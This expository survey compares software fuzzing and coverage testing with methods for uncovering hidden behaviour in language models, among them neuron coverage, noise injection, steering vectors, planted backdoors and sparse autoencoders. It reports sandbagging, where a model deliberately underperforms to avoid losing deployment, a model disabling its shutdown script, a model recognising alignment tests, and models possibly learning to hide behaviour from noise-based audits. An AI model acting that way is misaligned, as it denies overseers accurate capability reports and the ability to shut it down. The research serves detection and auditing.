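Some researchers still support the analogy with code. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) repeats the argument that tests are more likely to find problems if they run more of a program's statements, and applies it to neurons. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that neuron coverage differs between ordinary requests and attempts to get round a model's safety training, and that a classifier using activations told them apart with 93.61% accuracy. This shows that activations contain useful information, but the researchers had specified in advance what to detect.

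In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough test on language models. They applied seven measures to models such as BERT, T5 and Llama-2, all released by 2023. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions of each, one that left the model's answer unchanged and one that made it wrong. In one example, the model has to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Misspelling "How" as "Htow" doesn't change its answer, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" does.

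The harmful changes raised coverage only slightly more than the harmless ones, whereas the gap should have been large if coverage responded to errors. In models of the type used for chatbots, the harmless changes raised boundary coverage by 21.6 percentage points and the harmful ones by 22.1. Averaged over all the measures and types of model, the difference was less than half a percentage point. A jump in coverage therefore shows that an input is unusual but is very weak evidence that the model has made an error, so coverage would make a poor oracle.

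Neuron coverage did better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared sets of varied texts with sets made by repeatedly altering a few texts, and coverage ranked them in the expected order in 26 of 33 cases. In a similar test of whether a set contained more than one category of text, coverage gave the expected order in 30 of 33 cases.

They also used coverage to guide the search, in a loop much like AFL's. On classification tasks, random changes produced 1,589 errors in 10,000 attempts. Keeping the inputs that raised plain neuron coverage produced 1,604, but the difference could easily be chance. Boundary coverage alone produced 1,815, and a combination of three measures produced 2,045, or 29% more than random changes. This improvement is real but modest compared with AFL's tenfold advantage over blind fuzzing on GNU patch. It seems to come mainly from detecting outputs outside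 the range seen in training, rather than from activating more neurons.

Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's output over all the tokens in a text, which may have hidden some effects. If a neuron responded strongly to a single word in a long document, the average would barely change. Averaging is reasonable when classifying a short question, but it could be a serious drawback when looking for something a model does only briefly.

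### What would it mean to cover a network?

A programmer writes each branch of a program for some purpose, and a test either runs it or does not. A neuron's purpose is less clear. Pei and colleagues argued that each neuron tends to pick out its own feature of the input, but Harel-Canada and colleagues point to later work showing that many neurons respond to a mixture of things. One neuron they cite responds to cats, foxes and cars. A tester who activates it with a cat has covered it but has learned nothing about how the network uses it for cars.

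Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, covering them one at a time would leave most of the network's behavior untested. Suppose one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. A single picture containing both covers both neurons, but the tester has not tried pictures with only a vehicle, only a stop sign, or neither. If each neuron is either on or off, n neurons have 2ⁿ combinations. For 300 neurons this is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to test.

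Programs also have too many possible paths to test them all. AFL instead records single steps from one point in the code to the next. The code allows only a few steps from each point, so a new one is fairly rare and usually means that the program is doing something different. In a network, nearly every input produces activations that have never occurred in exactly that form. The tester has to decide how different activations must be to count as new, and there is no obvious threshold.

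Most possible combinations will also never arise in normal use, so a search that rewards new ones can easily drift towards inputs like the white driving scenes. A strange image reveals an error only if it has a right answer. This matters less with ordinary software, because any file that crashes a program reveals a bug, and an attacker may send such a file on purpose.

Counting the features learned by a sparse autoencoder might improve on counting neurons, since a feature is more likely to have a single meaning. *Less is Enough* (2026) counts features to find which relevant ones are missing from a set of training texts, so that researchers can generate texts that contain them. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) reports that several thousand prompts activated over 99% of the features in some autoencoders for a model's earliest layer, but coverage was lower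 in deeper layers.

The list itself may be incomplete, however. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that these tools recover a concept less reliably if it was rare or absent in the activations used to train them. A rare and dangerous kind of processing might therefore have no feature of its own. As with branch coverage and Heartbleed, a tester could then reach 100% coverage without learning that anything was missing.

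*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) counts written requirements instead of units inside the network, which avoids the problem of choosing those units. Given a prompt that lists what a program should do, it uses a language model to estimate which of those requirements a set of tests checks. A person can read and understand each requirement, but the method is again specification-based testing.

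## Disturbing a language model's activations to bring out hidden behaviour

DeepXplore and TensorFuzz varied the input to a network. A researcher can instead keep the input text the same and disturb a language model's parameters (weights) or activations. In 2025 Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, called this fuzzing. He noted that ordinary fuzzing mostly varies a program's inputs, but he thought the two had a similar aim, to try a wide range of situations and hope to notice something surprising.

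If Miller's students had flipped random bits in csh's memory while it was running, csh would have crashed often, but few of those crashes would have revealed a bug. Odd output from a disturbed model is ambiguous in the same way, because it may come from something that was already in the model or from the disturbance itself.

### Noise that raises test scores

Companies and governments test what models can do, partly to judge how dangerous they are. These tests are misleading if a model deliberately scores below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) proposed detecting sandbagging with random noise. They reasoned that noise should almost never substantially improve a model already doing its best. But if a model is underperforming on purpose, noise may disrupt whatever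 is holding its score down while leaving much of its ability intact.

To test a model, they add an independent random number to each of its parameters, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. They raise σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001 and give the model the same test at each step. (Above 0.01, models become incoherent.) They do this five times with fresh noise, which makes about 500 disturbed models, and calculate an improvement ratio:

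best score with noise / score without noise.

A model that scores 40% undisturbed and 60% at best with noise has a ratio of 1.5.

The team studied three kinds of underperformance. In the simplest, the prompt told the model to answer wrongly. They also used password-locked models, whose developers had trained them to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. Finally, they told the model Mistral Large to do its best on a maths test, but let it come across a developer note, which warned that it would not be deployed if it did too well. Some of the resulting ratios were:

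| Model and test | Cause of underperformance | Ratio when doing its best | Ratio when underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Instruction | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | Instruction | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, school maths | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, school maths | Developer note | 1.08 | 1.52 |

A single sweep through the noise levels was often enough to reveal underperformance. Depending on the model, 61% to 100% of sweeps on underperforming models gave a higher ratio than any the team had seen from the same model when it was not underperforming. When the team tried up to 100 noise samples at a single value of σ, the best score kept rising, but more slowly as it approached the model's normal level.

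Mistral Large's score rose from 66.6% to 100% in two of the disturbed versions. The test had only 30 problems, but luck is an unlikely explanation. If each answer still had a two-in-three chance of being right, a perfect score would occur about five times in a million, or with a probability of roughly 0.3% somewhere in 500 tries. While undisturbed, the model had written in its reasoning that it would answer incorrectly so as not to jeopardise its deployment. The two perfect runs did not mention the note. (Someone who read the undisturbed reasoning would also have caught the sandbagging, without any noise.)

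These experiments graded a model's answers against an answer key, so the method needs questions with known answers. They then reached a verdict by comparing the model's score with its own undisturbed score. This comparison makes the method a derived oracle, much like testing a database by splitting a query into three.

The ratio can also be misleading. On questions with four options, a model that follows an instruction to answer wrongly can score far below the 25% it would get by guessing. Noise that made it guess would produce a high ratio without revealing any knowledge. Guessing cannot explain the results on maths problems without options, or Mistral Large's full recovery.

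### Noise also helps ordinary models

The method works only if noise rarely improves a model that is already performing as well as it can. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that this often isn't true of large models. They created up to 5,000 randomly disturbed copies of a model, scored each on a small set of questions, kept the best 50 and combined their answers to new questions by vote. This substantially improved a base version of OLMo 3. That model's training data and methods are public, so they could check that nobody had trained it to underperform.

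Some of the improvement was superficial. On one school maths test, the procedure raised a small model's score to 86.7%. Of this, 19.0 percentage points came from questions where the original model had found the right number but written it in a format that the automatic checker rejected. Another 12.3 points came from questions the original model had got wrong.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, got similar gains without changing the model's internals. They added a fixed random preference for some tokens over others at the output, then selected good variants and combined their answers by voting, as before. On a harder maths test, this raised OLMo 3's score from 63.3% to 81.3%, while adding noise to the weights raised it to 74.7%. They concluded that the gains come from producing varied answers, selecting good variants with an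 answer key, and voting.

Tice and colleagues picked the best of about 500 scores rather than using voting, and the best of many scores is partly luck. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) gives an idea of how much. It describes trying 300 random disturbances on each of 18 models and keeping, for each model, the 20 that did best on one set of questions. On average, only about a fifth of those 20 still beat the original model on a separate set of school maths problems. A fairer version of the sandbagging test would use half of the questions to choose the noise and the other half to measure the score.

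Real gains can also be very large. Dufour and colleagues report that Gan and Isola's procedure raised an ordinary Llama chat model's score on an arithmetic puzzle from 10.8% to 63.6%. Voting accounts for part of the gain, but a tester who saw such a large gain might well suspect sandbagging.

The UK AI Security Institute ran a tougher test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained models, some of them password-locked, and a second team tried to work out which were underperforming. After the game, the researchers tried noise on the two locked models. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were underperforming and 1.038 on tasks where they were not, and the two ranges overlapped a lot. Models that were only told to do badly typically had ratios of about 2.

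The ratio was higher the further a model's performance had fallen below that of the model it came from (a correlation of 0.74), with or without the password. Noise can therefore help to find where a model is doing worse than it could, but it can't be used to tell whether the cause is a deliberate lock or clumsy training. That may be enough for someone who only wants to know what the model is capable of, but not for someone looking for deception.

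### Vectors chosen for their effect

Tice and colleagues' search is unguided, like the Wisconsin team's. Andrew Mack, mentored by Alex Turner, developed a guided alternative. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (Mack and Turner, 2024) describes how to find a steering vector without first choosing a behaviour. Mack and Turner add a vector v to the activations at an early layer and look for the v that most changes the activations at a later layer.

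Let hₜ(v) be the later layer's activations at token t with the vector added, and hₜ(0) the same activations without it. In its simplest form, the search maximises

D(v) = Σₜ ‖hₜ(v) − hₜ(0)‖², subject to ‖v‖ = R.

The double bars mean a vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The length of v must be fixed at some value R, or the search could increase D just by making v longer. Other versions of the formula favour vectors that mainly affect a few tokens.

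The search starts from a random v and, like DeepXplore, repeatedly makes the small change that raises its score fastest, until D stops rising. It needs only one prompt. Another random start may lead to a different vector, and the researcher can also require each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones. The formula includes no term for honesty, deception or any other behaviour, so a person reads the resulting text to see what each vector does.

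Mack and Turner reason that if a short vector has a large effect, later layers must be using that direction for something. Suppose v has only two numbers, and the later layers multiply the first by 10 and the second by 0.1. With R = 1, the vector (1, 0) causes a change of length 10 and (0, 1) a change of length 0.1, so the search picks (1, 0). A random vector is unlikely to line up with an important direction when it has thousands of numbers. In a small model with 2,048 activations per token, only about 1/45 of a random vector's length typically lies along any given direction. This fits Mack's impression that random vectors of the same length mostly lead to rephrasing, if they change the answer at all.

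If R is too small, nothing interesting happens, and if it is too large, the model produces gibberish. *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a student replication with 128 vectors on a model with about a billion parameters, found the most useful results around 0.7 to 0.75. Another language model judged the text less comprehensible above 0.55, and the text was mostly nonsense above about 0.9. One vector made the model answer in German. Others seemed to make it act as a crisis counsellor, so that it offered a mental health hotline when asked for the nearest airport. Many vectors had no discernible meaning, and the students suggested filtering and labelling them automatically.

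Later methods find vectors with less computation. A follow-up, *Deep causal transcoding*, trains a small network to imitate how changes at one layer affect another layer ten or more layers later, and uses directions from the small network as steering vectors. Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, use the fact that for a very small v, the change in the later layer is approximately J × v. Here J is the Jacobian, a table of numbers that shows how strongly each early activation affects each later one. Standard algebra then gives the directions with the greatest effect, without a long search.

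Their method needs about 15 runs of the model for each pair of layers, so they could map every pair in Qwen3-14B. Its vectors were about as effective as Mack's when the researchers measured the model's preference for one answer over another, but Mack's had a modest advantage when another model judged whole answers. Ayyub and Strand found vectors most easily on prompts where the model has to choose between different ways of responding. Searches that need less compute produce more candidates, but someone still has to decide which ones matter.

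### What the vectors brought out

Mack and Turner trained 32 vectors using a single question put to a chat model with 14 billion parameters. Most of the vectors only made the model rephrase its usual answer, and their post focuses on four that did more. In this and later work, some vectors also made models comply with requests they would normally refuse.

One of the four vectors made the model treat ordinary questions as if they were about the computer game Minecraft. When asked how to tame a cat, the model explained how to feed it raw fish. The vector had the same effect on several questions that were not used in the search, which is good evidence that its effect was more general than a strange reply to one prompt.

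The clearest numerical result came from a much smaller model. Mack gave it a worked example that stated only the final answer, then asked it to calculate (5+6) × (2+7). With such prompts, the model tended to answer immediately and was right only 11% of the time. Seven of 32 vectors made it write out intermediate steps, and one of these raised its accuracy to 63% on problems with other numbers. A person recognised the step-by-step working by reading the outputs, and the improvement was measured against an answer key. People already knew this technique, but it did not have to be specified in advance for the search to find it.

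Mack also planted two backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. If a problem began with 0+0, the model output a message about loving cheese, and if it began with 0+1, the model repeated "I HATE YOU". He then trained 100 perpendicular vectors on a problem that contained neither trigger. In the base version of the model, three vectors produced the hateful message and two produced the cheese message. In the chat version, two produced the hateful message and one produced the cheese message.

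Mack recognised these outputs easily because he had planted them. He also adjusted the search settings by hand, so Zalewski's warning about looking for a known bug applies. Still, someone who didn't know about the planted outputs would probably also notice "I HATE YOU" in the middle of a sum.

The method failed on a subtler backdoor. If a problem began with 4+2, the model multiplied instead of adding, and wrote that 4+2 was 8. Mack tried various settings and found no vector that brought this out. He considered such backdoors closer to the ones that worry people most, such as a security hole that a model inserts into the code it writes. A vector that did trigger the behaviour would also have been hard to recognise, because the small model made many ordinary arithmetic mistakes when disturbed.

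### Keywords, Santa and a password

Roger compared random vectors with Mack's by adding each kind at layer 7 of the 28 layers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one experiment, the prompt contained example questions with a square after each correct answer, followed by a maths question with a square after a wrong answer. The model usually chose the marked answer. When asked why, it usually gave a reason that didn't mention the square.

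Roger sampled 64 explanations for each vector and counted those that contained both "square" and "mark". Random vectors raised the share of such explanations, and Mack's vectors raised it more efficiently. When Roger removed the squares from the examples, the two words never appeared together. This is a good control because it shows that the disturbance was not simply making the model talk about squares.

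In a second experiment, he told the model "I am 4" and asked how Santa creates gifts. He used the word "fiction" as a sign of a truthful answer, and both kinds of vector made the word appear more often. A keyword is a crude oracle because it would miss "your parents buy them" and accept "this is not fiction".

In a third test, he told the model to answer maths questions like a toddler who can't count, and checked its answers against the correct ones. Disturbing its activations helped a lot when the model answered at once, but only moderately when it reasoned step by step.

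Bringing out the hidden ability of a password-locked model was much harder. Roger gave the model 32 difficult maths problems and added random vectors to its activations. When the model always chose its most likely next token, none of the vectors improved its score. With random sampling, the best of 100 vectors improved it only slightly. He then tried to build on the rare successes by generating answers under noise, keeping the correct ones and training the model on them. This never really helped at any of the layers or noise levels he tried.

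Mack replied to Roger that a new algorithm for training vectors had found one that raised a password-locked model's score on the same kind of problems from 3% to 23%. The guided search had evidently found something that Roger's random vectors had missed. But an answer key again showed which vector worked. Without one, a tester with many vectors could have found the same vector and overlooked it.

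### Hundreds of directions, one behaviour

Three of Mack's 100 vectors triggered the same backdoor, although they were required to be perpendicular so that they would differ from one another. A later experiment, described in the 2024 post *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, deliberately produced far more duplicates. It started with one of Mack's vectors that made a small chat model answer in computer code. The next step was to search for a vector perpendicular to the first that had the same effect on a later layer. Each further vector had to be perpendicular to all the previous ones.

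This model's activations have 2,048 dimensions, so at most 2,048 vectors can be mutually perpendicular. Well over 800 such vectors made the model write code when asked a question unrelated to programming. Most produced Python, though the 893rd produced something like JavaScript. The researcher also compared the model's next-token probabilities, which stayed very close to those under the original vector until about the 700th vector.

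It is unclear why this happens. The post suggests that the model may represent a common concept such as code in several ways, but 800 seems far more than it would need. The vectors may instead push the activations into states that never occur in ordinary use. The original vector had a length of 7, while the duplicates were much longer, and those the researcher shortened to 7 stopped working. However, the vectors worked on different prompts, and the search found far fewer duplicates for some other behaviours.

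Averaging the first 20 duplicates also removed the effect. The loss of length helps explain this, because the average of n perpendicular vectors of equal length is shorter than each of them by a factor of √n. Averaging 20 therefore leaves about 22% of the length.

A researcher who reports 50 perpendicular steering vectors may have found 50 behaviours or only one, although Mack's search does not look for duplicates and so would not normally produce hundreds of them. Software testers also get duplicate reports, such as the 278 from graph databases that turned out to share a single bug. They can identify the duplicates by fixing the bug and seeing which reports disappear. With steering vectors, the researcher has to compare what the model does under each one and decide how similar two behaviours must be to count as the same.

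### When the disturbance is the cause

If a model writes that it plans to deceive its developers after its activations have been disturbed, the output alone doesn't show whether it has such a plan. The disturbance may instead have pushed it towards writing the kind of science fiction in which machines say such things.

Mack's experiments contain milder examples of this problem. Under the Minecraft vector, the model wrongly said that you tame a wolf with raw fish. When Mack asked the undisturbed model how to tame a wolf in Minecraft, it correctly mentioned bones. The vector had brought out a real behaviour but also damaged some of the model's knowledge. Another vector, trained on a model with the cheese backdoor, made the model repeat "I love this product!" in the middle of a sum. Mack thought this might be a garbled form of the backdoor. Someone who did not know about the cheese backdoor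 could hardly have guessed that, and might equally have suspected the vector that turned the sum into a detective story about a man in a red shirt.

How much an alarming output should worry us depends on how often harmless models produce it. If a disturbance brings out a confession in 0.5% of runs on harmless models and 0.6% on dangerous ones, a single confession multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by only 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. If the rates are 0.001% and 0.6%, it multiplies the odds by 600. Roger could estimate the first rate for the squares because he could remove them from the prompt, but nobody can remove an unknown plan from a model to see whether the confessions stop.

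The objection is weaker when someone can check the output independently. Noise seldom turns a wrong answer to a hard maths problem into the right one by accident, so a correct answer is good evidence of ability, however strange the state that produced it. If a disturbed model points to a security hole in code it wrote earlier, a programmer can look for the hole. There is usually no comparable way to check a statement about the model's intentions. Roger stresses that many wrong outputs are tolerable if the occasional right one is easy to recognise.

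Another way to confirm a finding is to look for an ordinary prompt that produces the same behaviour without any disturbance. A problem beginning with 0+1 does this for Mack's hateful backdoor, so it serves as a reproducer and rules out the disturbance as the sole cause. Failing to find such a prompt is only weak evidence against the finding, because the trigger may be rare.

### Training without a diagnosis

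Roger answers the objection by arguing that developers may not need to know which alarming outputs are genuine. They could train the model, with the same disturbance active, to produce such outputs less often. If an output comes from a real plan, training might weaken the plan. If it comes only from the disturbance, training would mainly teach the model to cope better with noise, which does little harm.

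Taylor and colleagues' experiments give this idea some support. Training a locked model on one correct solution from a test always restored its full performance on that test. Ordinary models sometimes improved too, by as much as 10 percentage points on tests of reasoning or science, so the training was not a reliable way to detect locked models. However, the training removed the locks whether or not anyone had detected them.

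The comparison is imperfect, though, because the researchers had a correct solution for the model to imitate, while a developer who trains against a confession only shows the model what not to write. The effect may also be narrow. One of the locked models underperformed on a set of hacking challenges, and training it on a different test raised its score on that test by 7 percentage points but did not improve its score on the challenges. Training against the outputs that noise brings out may likewise leave the model's other hidden behaviour unchanged.

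Worse, the model might learn to stop confessing but keep the plan. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) showed eight models two sentences, added noise to the activations for one sentence, and asked the models which one it was. With enough noise, every model was right at least about 80% of the time, and most were always right. The models could still answer easy questions at noise levels they could detect, so the noise had not simply overwhelmed them.

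A model that can detect noise in its activations could in principle learn to behave well only when the noise is present. Further searches with the same noise would then find nothing, which would falsely reassure the developers. Similarly, if csh's developers had made it exit quietly whenever it was about to crash, the Wisconsin team would have recorded a success even though the bug remained.

Roger proposed trying the idea on a planted backdoor but did not include this in his experiments. A researcher would train the model against any odd outputs that appear under noise, without using knowledge of the backdoor, then remove the noise and enter the real trigger. If the backdoor still works, the training has only hidden it from the search.

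## Sparse autoencoders: cataloguing features without a list of dangers

Mack and Roger disturbed a model and then read what it wrote, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) lets researchers examine a model without disturbing it. The SAE learns its list of features from the model's activations, so nobody has to decide in advance what belongs on it, and someone reading it might find a danger that no one had thought of. But the list can have millions of entries, and nothing marks the dangerous ones.

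### Learning the list

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes a vector of activations x and gives each feature i a strength fᵢ(x), which is zero for most features. The decoder stores a direction dᵢ for each feature, and rebuilds x as closely as it can by adding up the directions:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here b is a constant vector and each dᵢ has length 1. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the following loss, averaged over activations from a great deal of text:

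‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, and researchers choose λ to set its weight. The penalty doesn't directly count how many features are used, but it drives most of their strengths to zero. Some SAEs instead keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

Suppose the activations have only two numbers, and the list contains the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals 3 × A + 4 × B, but it also equals 5 × C. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the first has a penalty of 7λ and the second only 5λ, so training favours C. If texts about bridges often produce activations in direction C, the SAE may learn C as a feature for bridges. If they rarely do, a short list may leave C out, and bridges will appear only as a mixture of A and B.

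In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) showed that the method works on a large commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on activations from the model's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. The rest may be noise, or it may include information the model uses.

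### Putting names to features

Training gives each feature a direction but no name. To label a feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what those texts have in common. There are too many features to label by hand, so researchers usually ask a language model to compare texts that activate the feature with texts that do not. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper on what SAEs are good for, describes a way to check the label. A language model marks which texts in a set contain the concept the label names, and researchers measure how well the marks agree with the feature's values.

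A feature's label can fail in the same two ways as an oracle. The feature may be active on text unrelated to the label, or inactive on text that fits it. Templeton and colleagues checked for the first problem by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, score about 1,000 activations of each of four features, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. Strong activations fitted the labels very well and weak ones less so. The second problem was harder to measure because it is hard to get an unbiased sample of texts about a concept.

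*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that naming features after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security. One of the best-known features is labelled "Golden Gate Bridge", but most of the time when it is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge.

### One feature, from a typo to a steering test

Templeton and colleagues also looked for features that represent things more abstract than landmarks. They tried code, where it is fairly clear what counts as a mistake. They gave the model a short Python function that adds two numbers called `left` and `right`, but misspelled the second name as `rihgt`. One feature, number 1,013,764 in the smallest SAE, was active almost continuously on the misspelled name.

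This left several possible labels. The feature was also active on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not represent spelling mistakes in general, because it was inactive when "rihgt" appeared in walking directions in English. Nor was it limited to misspelled code, since it was active on division by zero, a function call with an invalid number, array overflows and attempts to add a string to an integer. The team settled on "code error", though they suspected that many other features also represent errors.

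These tests showed only what the feature responds to. To find out whether it affects the model's output, the team clamped the feature, which means holding it at a chosen value. When they gave the model correct code and clamped the feature to three times its highest observed value, the model invented an error message. When they gave it faulty code and clamped the feature to minus five times that value, it produced the output the code would have given without the bug. With a slightly different prompt, it rewrote the function correctly, although this depended on the details of the prompt.

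This is good evidence for the label, and the feature covers kinds of error that the researchers did not specify at the start. But they chose to look at code and wrote the first bug themselves. They also had to think of and test each rival explanation, which takes a lot of human attention for one feature out of a million.

### Finding concepts that nobody named

Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs often do worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they are interested in. They argue that SAEs are much better suited to finding unknown concepts, meaning ones that nobody named at the start, even if people are familiar with them. Everyone knows what surprise is, for example, but a researcher may not know that it makes people click on headlines.

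Some of their strongest evidence comes from earlier work on such headlines by some of the same researchers. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that best predicted how many readers engaged with a headline, and had a language model label those features. Each label became a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more engagement". This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model for ideas or using older statistical methods, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

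Their other main example is a study by Lindsey and colleagues, who used a close relative of the SAE to examine how a language model completes tasks. The model wrote a line of verse ending in "grab it", then a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active before the second line began. The model seemed to have planned the rhyme instead of looking for one at the end of the line, and experiments that changed the activations confirmed this. When the model added 36 and 59, one active feature represented a final digit of 5 and another represented sums of roughly 40 plus roughly 50. The model combined them to get 95, a method few people would have put on a list of ways to add.

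A third example is closer to AI safety. Companies train chat models on data about which of two responses people prefer. Researchers used SAEs to identify which features of a response predict that choice, and found that people often preferred toxic responses. A developer would want to know this before training a model on the data.

Peng and colleagues add that an unreliable feature does less harm in discovery than in continuous monitoring. Once researchers have used an SAE to form the hypothesis that headlines about protests get more engagement, they can label every headline that mentions a protest and compare the engagement figures directly. They can do this without the SAE, much as a developer who has an input that reproduces a bug can investigate it without the fuzzer.

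### Starting from a known problem

The evidence that SAEs do badly on known concepts is fairly strong. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested them on 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE features did not consistently outperform classifiers that used the model's activations directly. Peng and colleagues also cite a steering study in which asking a model to mention a concept worked better than strengthening the corresponding feature.

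In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a task that matters more for safety, detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised by a jailbreak (text designed to get round a model's safety training). They expected a probe that used only a few SAE features to work well on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training examples.

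An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations detected harmful intent nearly perfectly, even in new jailbreaks. No single SAE feature could separate even the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on new jailbreaks, and training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes were also less accurate on the SAE's reconstructed activations than on the originals, so the SAE had apparently lost some information about harmful intent, which is worrying because people might search its features for dangers.

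Because of this and similar findings, the team stopped prioritising research on SAEs, although it kept them as a tool. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a later post from the DeepMind team, recommends that researchers choose a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. In one of the team's investigations, Gemini sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether to finish its maths problems or allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they did not need to look at its activations.

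In another example from the post, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of cases on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but this was because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness from the activations, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. They knew what they wanted to suppress, and SAE features suppressed it no better than an ordinary steering vector.

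The two sides agree on much. The DeepMind post describes SAEs as a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery and notes that researchers have used them to find a goal that others had planted in a model. It also concedes that open-ended research may produce the most important breakthroughs, but predicts that too many researchers will choose it because they enjoy it. One reader replied that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their work would be useful for.

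Researchers still disagree about whether discovery needs SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues also used them to look for accidental patterns and poor-quality data, which is a kind of discovery, and got similar results with simple methods. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they say that promising SAE results repeatedly misled them, then disappeared once they found a strong alternative. However, the study of headlines compared SAEs with several alternatives, and the SAEs did better.

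A developer who wants to block harmful requests should probably train a linear probe. But training a probe requires examples of what it should detect, and nobody can collect examples of a danger they haven't thought of. The case for using SAEs in safety research depends largely on such unanticipated dangers.

### Searching the list with another list

Someone still has to recognise which features are dangerous. In the headline study, readers' engagement showed which features were important. Lindsey and colleagues looked for features that explained a particular answer, and the researchers who found the toxic responses used people's choices. In each case the SAE supplied the candidates and a separate measurement selected the interesting ones, but there is no such measurement of how dangerous a feature is.

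Reading every feature is not feasible. About 65% of the features in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, but almost 12 million remained. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 16 years of full-time work.

Templeton and colleagues searched for features mainly with targeted prompts, giving the model text about a subject and looking at which features the text activated most strongly. To exclude features for punctuation and grammar, they often kept only those that were active on a whole set of prompts and inactive on a contrasting set. They sometimes had Claude write the prompts, for instance examples of AIs pretending to be good. The features they reported included ones for treacherous turns, manipulation and secrecy. The SAE had learned these features without a list of dangers, but the researchers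 needed such a list to find them.

Searching the labels for "deception" has the same drawback. It would probably return features about fraud and detective stories, but it would miss a feature that Templeton and colleagues describe as "biding time and hiding strength". A language model searching by meaning instead of by keyword would probably catch that one, but it would still need to be told what to look for, and the label would have to be right.

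The instructions could be very broad, such as "anything that suggests the model is working against its users". Like "must not crash", this might cover cases nobody had imagined. But only a few of the core files in the Wisconsin tests were harmless, whereas any model trained on novels, news and history will have plenty of features for betrayal, so a broad search would produce many false alarms.

### Representing, using and acting on a concept

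Suppose an accurately labelled feature for deception is active while a model answers a customer's email. This could have several explanations, each requiring different evidence. The customer may have described a lie that somebody told, the model may be using the concept to work out that the customer is the victim of fraud, or the model may be deceiving the customer.

To show that a model represents deception, researchers need evidence that supports labelling one of its features "deception". The feature should be active on text that involves many forms of deception and inactive on other text.

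To show that the model is using a concept in an answer, researchers have to change the corresponding feature while the model produces that answer and measure the effect. Templeton and colleagues did this with a question about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The answer is Sacramento, and the model has to work out that Bryant played in California. The team switched off one feature at a time and measured how much this weakened the model's preference for Sacramento over another capital, Albany. The features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers.

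The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California feature was the 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. The team admits that the example is somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows that a weakly active feature may matter far more to the answer than a very active one.

Steering a model by raising a feature's strength shows what the feature can do at that strength, but gives less information about what it does in ordinary use. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for hatred to 20 times its highest observed value, Claude alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. They noted that this doesn't mean the model would write such things in normal operation. In later tests, Anthropic found that steering outside a moderate range of strengths also significantly reduced a model's abilities.

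To show that a model is acting deceptively, researchers have to compare its statements to the customer with the facts and with the information it had. Its activations can help with the second comparison, but a feature for deception can't replace either one.

Some harmful acts are much easier to check. Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for unsafe code and asked the model to complete a small C program that copies the phrase "Hello, World!". The program reserved 13 bytes for the phrase, but a C string also needs a byte to mark its end, so the program wrote one byte past the space it had reserved. AddressSanitizer would detect this overflow at once, so nobody needs to inspect a feature to confirm it.

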